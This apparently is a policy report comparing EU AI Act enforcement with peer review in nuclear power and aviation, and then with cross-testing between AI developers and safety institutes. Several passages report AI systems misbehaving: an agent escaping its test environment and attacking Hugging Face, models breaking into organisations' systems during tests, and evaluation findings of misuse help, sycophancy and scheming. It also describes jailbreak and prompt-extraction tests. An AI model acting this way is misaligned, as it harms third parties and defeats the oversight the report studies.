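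The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office also asked what access external evaluators get and what the company does with their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). These questions about evaluators are useful for assurance because an evaluation means little if the evaluator saw only part of the model or the company ignored the result. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on arranging external evaluations.

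The requests followed two sets of incidents that became public in July. An agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says the Commission was in close contact with both companies, and describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

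The sources leave it unclear whether the companies had to answer the requests of August 2026. Mätzler gives the title of the letters as "Simple request for information" but adds that they were not as simple as that suggests. For some AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, EU law provides for a "simple" request, which companies may ignore, and a stronger kind that the Commission issues by formal decision. Mondaq explains this difference but calls the August requests legally binding.

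The text of the Act supports Mondaq's account. Under Article 91, a model provider that receives a request "shall supply the information requested", and the article does not provide for voluntary requests. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. That article imposes duties on model providers, so Article 91 is almost certainly the legal basis for the requests. They were therefore binding despite their title.

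A company that ignored its letter could still argue that the word "simple" misled it and that it was not negligent. Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not of fines for silence. This argument might reduce or prevent a fine, but it would not make the request voluntary.

No formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines under these rules appear to have become public by early December 2026, though the AI Office may have taken further steps confidentially.

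### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The rules for recruitment, credit, education, policing and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that lawmakers delayed these rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

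The Omnibus delayed some of the Act's protections, including some for hospitals that buy diagnostic systems. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, such as OpenAI's and Google's duty to assess systemic risks, or the Commission's power to fine these providers.

It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect the company's premises and interview people when it investigates such a system. The Act doesn't give it the same power to inspect premises when it investigates the model itself, although evaluators may get access to the computers that host the model. An investigation of a frontier developer's popular chatbot could therefore produce evidence that a request about the model would not.

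### Whether the fine is large enough

A company that is late with its safety work can delay the release or release the model anyway and risk a fine. A simple comparison, with invented figures, shows how strong the deterrent is:

expected fine = maximum fine × chance of detection and punishment

revenue lost = annual revenue × share that depends on the new model × 2/52

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion last year would face a maximum fine of 3% of that, or €600 million. If it expects a 25% chance that the Commission will detect the breach and impose the full fine, the expected fine is €150 million. If its revenue is still €20 billion a year and 20% of it depends on the new model, a two-week delay would cost about €154 million. A company that cared only about these two amounts would be almost indifferent between complying and taking the risk.

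AI companies often publish a run rate instead of turnover. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so in a fast-growing company it can be far above last year's turnover. If the developer's run rate has risen to €60 billion, the maximum fine is still €600 million, rather than the €1.8 billion that 3% of the run rate would be. But the delay now costs three times as much, because the company loses revenue at today's rate.

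| Invented case | Expected fine | Revenue lost in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue steady at €20 billion, 25% chance of punishment | €150 million | €154 million |
| Run rate of €60 billion, 25% chance | €150 million | €462 million |
| Run rate of €60 billion, punishment certain | €600 million | €462 million |
| Revenue steady at €20 billion, all of it dependent on the new model, punishment certain | €600 million | €769 million |

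In the second case, the fine would outweigh the delay only if the chance of punishment were at least 77%. These figures overstate the deterrent by assuming that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. But they also treat all lost revenue as lost profit, which understates the deterrent, because running a model is expensive and some customers would buy two weeks later. If half the lost revenue would have gone on costs, the delay in the first case would cost the company only €77 million, and the fine would deter it.

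Growth may also expose the company to a larger fine. The "preceding" year probably means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law. If an investigation took two years, the Commission would apply the 3% to a later and perhaps much higher turnover. Managers focused on next month's release may give this little weight.

Losing access to the EU market could cost the developer more than any fine. If it earns a fifth of its €20 billion annual revenue in the EU, a ban there would cost it about €11 million in revenue a day, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. At a run rate of €60 billion, the loss would exceed the fine after just over 18 days. But a ban would also take the product away from European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission might hesitate to impose one. Guzman and Meyer make the same point about trade sanctions.

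The Commission also faces pressure from abroad. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. If companies expect such threats to work, they will consider a fine much less likely than the AI Office finding a breach.

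### Whether binding means assured

Most of the evidence that a provider complies with the Act comes from the provider itself, which runs the tests, writes the documents and describes its own incidents. A provider could mislead the AI Office by reporting only the tests that its model passed. The Act includes several safeguards against this. The Commission can fine a provider for false or incomplete information and can examine the model itself. Employees can report breaches through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU, who must resign and inform the AI Office if the provider appears to be breaking the rules.

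These checks make lying riskier, but they depend on the AI Office having enough skilled people. Virkkunen told interviewers that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them takes much expertise and time. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on the Scientific Panel. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Until the AI Office completes an evaluation, outsiders cannot know how well it can test a company's claims.

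The Act also does not require approval before release. A drug company normally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has authorised it, but an AI developer can decide for itself to put a model on the market. The AI Office may receive the model report on the day the model is released. Supporters of the Act can reply that the Commission knows about large models in advance, because companies must notify it, and that it can act urgently. However, an interim ban requires initial evidence of a breach, so a model can go on sale if its tests are inconclusive. Miotti and Wasil want to prevent this by making developers prove safety first.

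Another gap is that the Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to both an army and the public still has to comply for the public product, but the Act gives people outside the military no information about how safe the army's version is.

The exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market matters more for frontier developers. A company in California that used a powerful model only for its own research would not have placed it on the EU market and would appear to have none of these duties. Yet the incidents disclosed in July happened during tests, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be on sale in Europe to cause harm. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a test meant to stay confined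 may not count as one. Article 55 also requires the company to assess risks that stem from development, but only after it releases the model, when the dangerous period may already be over.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have had a duty to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers but does little damage, the incident might meet none of these conditions,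 even though regulators would want to know about it.

There is also disagreement about how the Commission should use its powers. An official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies, which resembles the management approach of Chayes and Chayes. Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission before enforcement began, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission's willingness to use penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months later, the Commission has asked questions that companies are legally required to answer, but has imposed no known penalty. The companies may be cooperating or the Commission may be cautious, and outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

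### The five questions

1. What does the developer promise? It has to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not have to keep risk below a level set in law.

2. Who checks, and with what access? The company checks first, sometimes with external evaluators. The AI Office can demand documents and examine the model as closely as the company's own staff can, but has not publicly done so yet.

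3. What follows from failure? The Commission can order changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It cannot stop the company from running the model elsewhere.

4. Whom does the regime cover? It covers providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, with the strictest duties for models with systemic risk. Models that companies use only internally outside the EU largely escape.

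5. Can outsiders see the result? They can see very little of it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and companies must publish a summary of their training data. The technical documents are confidential, and the Commission did not name any recipient of its August requests until October. A Brazilian or Japanese official who wanted to know whether a model was safe could learn that it was on the list, but would have no right under the Act to see the evidence.

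## Peer review in nuclear power and aviation

Brazil and France both belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so Brazil can read France's report on its own reactors, send written questions about it and expect answers. This gives Brazilian officials more information about the safety of a French reactor than they would have about an AI model. Brazil cannot send inspectors into a French reactor or punish France for a bad answer.

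Nuclear power and civil aviation have relied on peer review, or something close to it, for decades. AI governance researchers often look to the nuclear field for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because learning that a policy would not carry over is also useful.

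### States that review states

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a binding treaty that governments negotiated after the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979) and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986). It has been in force since October 1996. Each party must have a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and must keep it separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Each must also make all reasonably practicable improvements to older reactors. If a reactor still falls short, the party should plan to shut it down, though it may consider its energy needs in choosing when.

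The treaty contains no technical limits and no penalties. Its drafters called it an "incentive Convention" in the preamble (reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*) and committed states to principles instead of detailed standards. Most governments regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility. A few governments without reactors, whose neighbours had them, would have preferred binding technical standards and an international regulator. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, the treaty also had to be lenient enough for governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to sign, because their reactors worried other countries most.

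The review runs in three-year cycles. Each party submits a national report at least seven and a half months before the meeting. The others can post written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due a month before it, according to *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that hosts the meetings. The parties then meet in Vienna for two weeks and split into country groups. Each country presents its report to its group and takes more questions, and the group agrees by consensus on the country's good practices and on the "challenges" it should work on. The country's next national report has to respond to these. Because a country belongs to the group that reviews it, consensus presumably gives it some say over how severe the wording is.

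Of the 98 parties, 87 attended the April 2026 meeting. The parties had sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79, and the groups identified 164 challenges, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). But 13 parties submitted no report, another 11 submitted theirs late, and 33 asked no questions. The parties concluded that this limits how effective the review can be.

None of the 13 countries with missing reports has a nuclear power station, so the missing reports are less serious than they might appear. Bangladesh is more worrying because it is building its first station and was one of three parties that did not respond to the written questions they received. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has never joined.

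GAO surveyed 64 parties to the Convention in 2009 and 2010, and nearly all of the 32 that replied called it useful. Officials from China and Pakistan told GAO that it had influenced their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent. But half of the respondents said the Convention was less useful because it has no performance measures for tracking systematically whether a country is getting safer. The respondents were judging a process they run themselves, and GAO published the survey in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident.

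About two-thirds of these governments also opposed letting the public watch the discussions, and some said their reports had become fuller because the debates were confidential. This may well be true, but confidentiality gives the public less information. In 2005, 30 of the 55 parties that had to submit a report published it on the IAEA's website. In 2008, fewer than half of the 60 parties did, and Japan was one of eight countries that had stopped publishing theirs. The rule has since changed, and the IAEA now publishes each report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects.

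### Operators that review operators

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, and still fund it. They modeled it on the US Navy's nuclear fleet because of the fleet's safety record, and a retired admiral became INPO's first chief executive, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

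About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a nuclear station. They observe control room crews, review maintenance records and interview staff at every level. INPO then grades the station from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not make the grades public, but once a year it shows every station's grade to the companies' chief executives at a meeting. An executive whose station received a 4 must therefore face peers who also run reactors and understand what that grade means.

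Poor INPO grades can cost operators money as well as embarrass them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear stations against damage, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The operators own this insurer, so they would share the cost of one another's accidents.

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, that after Three Mile Island nuclear companies had little choice but to let other companies inspect them. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public and politicians against every reactor, including the best-run ones, so even careful companies depended on how safely the others ran their plants. They could also be open with one another because most of them sold electricity in separate regions at that time and did not compete for customers.

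An example with invented figures shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible $10 billion and each of 49 other companies $1 billion, through new rules and lost public support. A $20 million repair would lower the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points.

saving to the company = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

saving to the industry = 0.001 × ($10 billion + 49 × $1 billion) = $59 million

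On its own, the company would not make the repair, because it would spend $20 million to save $10 million. The other 49 companies would want the repair made, and INPO gives them a way to find out about the problem and press the company to fix it.

Rees considers INPO a major cause of the improvement in American nuclear safety and a surprising success for self-regulation. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to INPO. At Peach Bottom, a station in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. Its criticism carried more weight after the NRC shut the station in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors how badly management had failed, and in 1988 the chairman and the president left.

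INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

After Chernobyl, operators in other countries joined the Americans in a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which had less power over its members. In a 2011 presentation, Felgate, who managed WANO at the time, reported that it had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once. It aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 stations had gone longer than that between reviews, some of them 10 to 13 years. WANO also asked operators for at least one incident report per reactor each year, but it received none for about 30 reactors. Of the most important incidents in 2010,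 62% were directly related to problems that operators had already met elsewhere.

### What the reviews missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami almost 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan. The station lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

The tsunami danger at Fukushima was foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011) reports that, within three months of the accident, a team of IAEA experts concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites. European countries had greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events after water flooded the Blayais station in France in 1999, and Japanese operators knew this. A study by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) finds that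 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, could and should have done the same. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had not reviewed TEPCO's tsunami simulations.

In 2007, less than four years before the accident, an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission examined NISA. For these missions, the IAEA sends specialists from other countries' regulators to compare a regulator's practices with the IAEA's safety standards, after the host country has assessed itself. According to an annex to the IAEA's report on the accident, the mission commended Japan for updating its legal and governmental framework. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later pointed out that the review was limited in scope and that the government had not requested the usual follow-up.

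A mission of this kind looks at laws and procedures, so it might have discovered that NISA was too close to the companies it regulated, though nobody should have expected it to discover that a sea wall was too low. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that NISA had told operators they need not plan for a complete loss of power at a station, and had then asked them to write the justification. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that NISA ignored several requests for the evidence and that the inquiry had to use its legal powers to get it. The visitors in 2007 were guests and had no such powers.

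WANO responded to the Fukushima accident by widening its reviews, which had concentrated on how people ran a plant. It started 12 projects for more than 460 reactors and lists the fundamentals of safe design among them. A WANO commission also recommended changes to make its peer reviews more credible. Less than a year after Fukushima, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all power during maintenance, and the cooling water began to heat up. According to Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO*, the station manager hid this from the regulator and his own head office. When IAEA experts surveyed the staff that May, only 23.2% responded positively when asked whether safety was their overriding priority.

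Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012. In 2016 an IAEA team found the new body independent and transparent, but advised it to build up its technical competence.

### The attempt to make the Convention stricter

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the Convention. The paragraph would have required parties to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Parties would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants. Two-thirds of the parties that voted agreed to hold a conference on the proposal, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015.

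The conference worked by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that opponents argued national parliaments would take years to ratify the change, which would distract from getting every party to take a full part in the reviews. They also argued that a more punishing treaty might scare off countries already reluctant to let others review them. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, explained the opposition differently, saying that some governments could hardly have got the change through at home and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

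Instead, the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which creates no legal duty. Its text, in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), is close to the Swiss proposal on new plants but weaker on existing ones. Countries are to assess existing plants regularly to identify improvements that serve the same objective, and to make those that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The Convention already required reasonably practicable improvements, so for existing plants the Declaration mostly gave governments a clearer aim for something they already had to do.

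Raustiala describes this kind of trade, in which governments that cannot agree on a binding text settle for a pledge. The pledge still became part of the review, because the parties agreed to cover the new principles in their national reports and to question one another about them. At the 2026 meeting they noted that these reports, which the countries write themselves, confirmed "continued alignment" with the Declaration.

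### Review as a legal duty in Europe

By the time of the Vienna conference, the European Union's members had already accepted as law much of what Switzerland wanted. In July 2014 the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same members as the EU, amended its Nuclear Safety Directive. Unlike the AI Act, a directive binds states, which must write it into their own law for companies. The amended directive says states must ensure that operators design new plants to avoid early or large radioactive releases, and must use the same objective to decide on reasonably practicable improvements to older plants.

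The directive also makes peer review compulsory. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite foreign experts to review them. The duty applies even to states without a reactor, such as Malta, which has put it into its regulations. At least once every six years, the member states must also choose one technical topic together, and each must report on it for the others to review.

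The EU's first topical peer review of nuclear safety began in 2017 and covered ageing. Sixteen EU countries took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Each reported on how its operators check electrical cables, buried pipes, reactor vessels and concrete containment buildings for signs of wear. Experts from the other countries sent questions and then met in 2018 to compare the answers. They found that every country with nuclear power stations had a programme for managing ageing and that none had major deficiencies. They were less satisfied with research reactors, where operators in several countries did not manage ageing systematically. They also wanted closer attention to pipes that inspectors cannot easily reach, and to plants that had stood unfinished or shut down for long periods. The countries then published plans for dealing with the findings. The second review, on fire protection,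 began in 2023.

A narrow topic makes it harder to give a vague answer. A national report under the Convention covers a country's entire nuclear safety programme, so readers can easily miss a weak point. If 19 countries all explain how they inspect buried pipes, a country that hardly inspects them will stand out.

The legal duty to hold the review is stricter than the duty to act on its findings. If a member state refused to take part, the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The state must also follow up the findings, but it has some freedom in how it does so, and the Commission would find it much harder to prove in court that a particular repair was overdue.

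### An international body that audits states

Aviation has a stronger system, although it is not strictly peer review. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. It does not inspect individual airlines. Many of its auditors are specialists on loan from national authorities, so peers still do much of the work.

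The auditors work through several hundred standard questions. They might ask whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors, or whether it checks an airline properly before granting it a licence. ICAO publishes the result as a percentage:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 questions would score 70%, which is near the world average. Every question counts equally, so a state could get a good score despite one dangerous failing. ICAO deals with such failings separately, by declaring a "significant safety concern" if a state lets an airline or another licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. It publishes the concern if the state does not resolve it quickly.

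ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can keep it out. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, states have to recognise one another's licences and certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and the EU each decide for themselves which foreign authorities are good enough:

- The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. If it puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States, though they can usually keep the ones they have.
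- The EU's air safety list bans airlines from its airspace, either individually or all those from one country. After its update in June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines, and it included 142 of them because authorities in 17 countries oversaw them poorly.

Thailand shows how these measures work together. After an audit in early 2015, ICAO published a significant safety concern about the way Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights from Thailand, and in December the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2. The EU reviewed the same problems but banned no Thai airline. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and re-examined its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until 2025. The published finding quickly put pressure on Thailand, but other governments disagreed about how serious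 the problems were and when Thailand had fixed them.

Accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether better audit scores mean fewer of them. The world average has recently been around two per million departures, and most of these kill nobody. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident every five years and would have about a 37% chance of having none in that time. If it were twice as safe, the chance would be about 61%. Five years without an accident would therefore reveal little about how well its aviation authority was doing. Researchers can combine data from many countries to get larger numbers, but countries with high scores also tend to be richer and to have newer aircraft and better airports. Even a strong correlation between scores and accident rates would not show how much the oversight contributed.

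The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show another limit of such audits. Indonesia's audit score rose from about 45% to about 80% in 2017, and in June 2018 the EU removed the last Indonesian airlines from its list of banned airlines. That October, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Investigators found faults in the airline's maintenance and a dangerous flaw in the aircraft's control software. The FAA had certified the design, and other countries' authorities had largely relied on its judgement. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months later. An audit of Indonesia's authority could not have found a mistake made in the United States, and few governments had thought they needed to check the FAA.

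| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | INPO | ICAO audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members promise | To regulate reactors by general principles | To run reactors to the industry's own standard of excellence | To oversee aviation by ICAO's detailed standards |
| Who checks, with what access | Other states, from a written report | INPO staff and engineers from other companies, on site | ICAO auditors, mostly at the national authority |
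| What follows from failure | Questions and a recorded "challenge" | Pressure from other executives and higher premiums | Other states may restrict flights |
| Who is covered | 98 parties; Iran is outside | All US nuclear power operators | 193 states |
| What outsiders see | A summary, and most national reports | Almost nothing | The score and unresolved serious concerns |

### When peer review works

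Reviewers need to know the work at least as well as the people they review. INPO borrows engineers who run reactors themselves. Under the Convention, knowledge is spread less evenly. When GAO surveyed the parties, they always put the six countries with the most reactors in separate country groups, so the most experienced governments never reviewed one another within a group. More than three-quarters of the parties that answered the survey also lacked the money or staff to send someone to every group. In 2026 the parties noticed that groups still used different methods and reached different results.

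Reviewers also need to see things that those under review have not chosen to show them. INPO's teams can watch a night shift, while a country group has only a document and whatever its members know from elsewhere. Even a willing government may lack access to a plant. Russian forces occupy Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear station, and no procedure under the Convention can change that. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the occupation prevents Ukraine's authorities from regulating the station effectively.

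Reviewers must have something to lose if those they review fail. American nuclear operators did, because one accident could have shut them all down. This shared stake depends on the public blaming the entire industry. If it blames only the company responsible, competitors may gain from an accident and have less reason to prevent it. The stake is different in aviation, where governments want to protect their citizens on foreign aircraft and people living under the flight path. They therefore have a reason to read ICAO's audits even if their own airlines would welcome a foreign rival's failure.

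Finally, someone has to be able to act on what the reviewers find. A company's board, its insurer or the NRC can act on INPO's findings, and a government can act on ICAO's by refusing a landing. Before Fukushima, Japan's operators knew about the flood at Blayais and how European countries responded. Another review could have repeated the warning, but TEPCO would still have needed a regulator, an insurer or a board that insisted on better defences.

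## Peer review of AI developers

AI has no equivalent of INPO, but Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, twice proposed something close to it in 2026. In July he said that leading companies should review one another's models before release and that government should step in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he proposed that each company give its competitors early access to new models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The competitors would run their own safety tests and warn the public about any problem the developer left unsolved, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to take part, but La Tercera's *Elon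 Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that his rivals had not agreed.

The case for such a scheme rests on four premises, which match the conditions that peer review needs in nuclear power and aviation:

- Other developers have the expertise to find dangerous behaviour in a model.
- They would all suffer from a serious accident at one of them, so they have a reason to look hard.
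- They can get enough access to find what matters.
- A developer that learns of a problem from its competitors will do something about it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both worked through the API that any paying developer can use. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters would not interrupt the tests.

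Anthropic mainly used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played users and invented situations for the model being tested. It held roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and a second copy of Claude scored them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports no egregious misalignment in any model, but concerning behaviour in all of them. OpenAI (2025) ran its own standard tests, such as hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it.

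| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, bombs or planned attacks; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| OpenAI | Obeying the system's instructions over the user's | The Claude models did as well as OpenAI's best, or slightly better |
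| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's training) | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Inventing facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

These results support the premise about expertise. Anthropic tested scenarios outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whether a model would report its owner's wrongdoing to journalists, and OpenAI found this useful. But engineers who know their own model well may handle another company's badly. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored below o3 until the testers allowed for mistakes by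 the automatic grader.

Anthropic and OpenAI had narrow access to each other's systems. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because the model did not work with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company tested the finished products, ChatGPT and Claude, which have additional safeguards. Nor did either company test a model before release, examine how the other protects its model weights or interview the other's staff. Access this limited provides the lowest level of assurance on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

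The exercise provides little evidence about whether findings change developers' behaviour, because all six models were already on sale. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, since they take a lot of organising.

The companies also remained competitors. iAfrica reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude and alleged that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

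### The agreement that came close in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract for further tests. The Information first reported this on 21 September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden risks, and neither would have kept the other's data. A contract would have been an advance on the 2025 arrangement because either company, though no outsider, could have brought a claim if the other withdrew its cooperation.

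Accounts differ on what happened next. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a podcast's statement that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". It suggests trade secrets and legal liability as explanations, but these are an investment writer's guesses, and nobody involved has publicly explained why the agreement did not go ahead.

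Even if it had, it might not have prevented the July attack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and on a more powerful unreleased model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*. The agreement did not cover unreleased models, and Anthropic's engineers could not have inspected OpenAI's test environment through an API.

### Joint tests by governments

Governments have cooperated for longer. Several have set up AI safety institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that these institutes combine technical expertise with the standing of a public body. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU formed a network that does not include China. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

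The network has run three joint exercises:

- In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts that were missing from a document it had been given. They found that small differences in method affected the results.
- In the second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and so did the AI models that the testers used as judges, when human reviewers checked their scores.
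- In July 2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and paid less attention to how well each model did.

The number of attempts shows how much a choice of method can matter. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One that allows ten, and counts any success, will report:

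1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Both figures are correct. A government that read only "20%" might consider the model fairly harmless, although a patient attacker would usually succeed.

In these exercises, the institutes mainly review each other's testing rather than the developers. This helps when one state has to rely on another's account of its developers. If Japan has run the same test as Britain and knows why their results differ, it has better grounds for trusting the next British result. But the network has no right to examine a developer's unreleased models, and a joint exercise on a public model does not assess the company that developed it.

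### The Hiroshima reports

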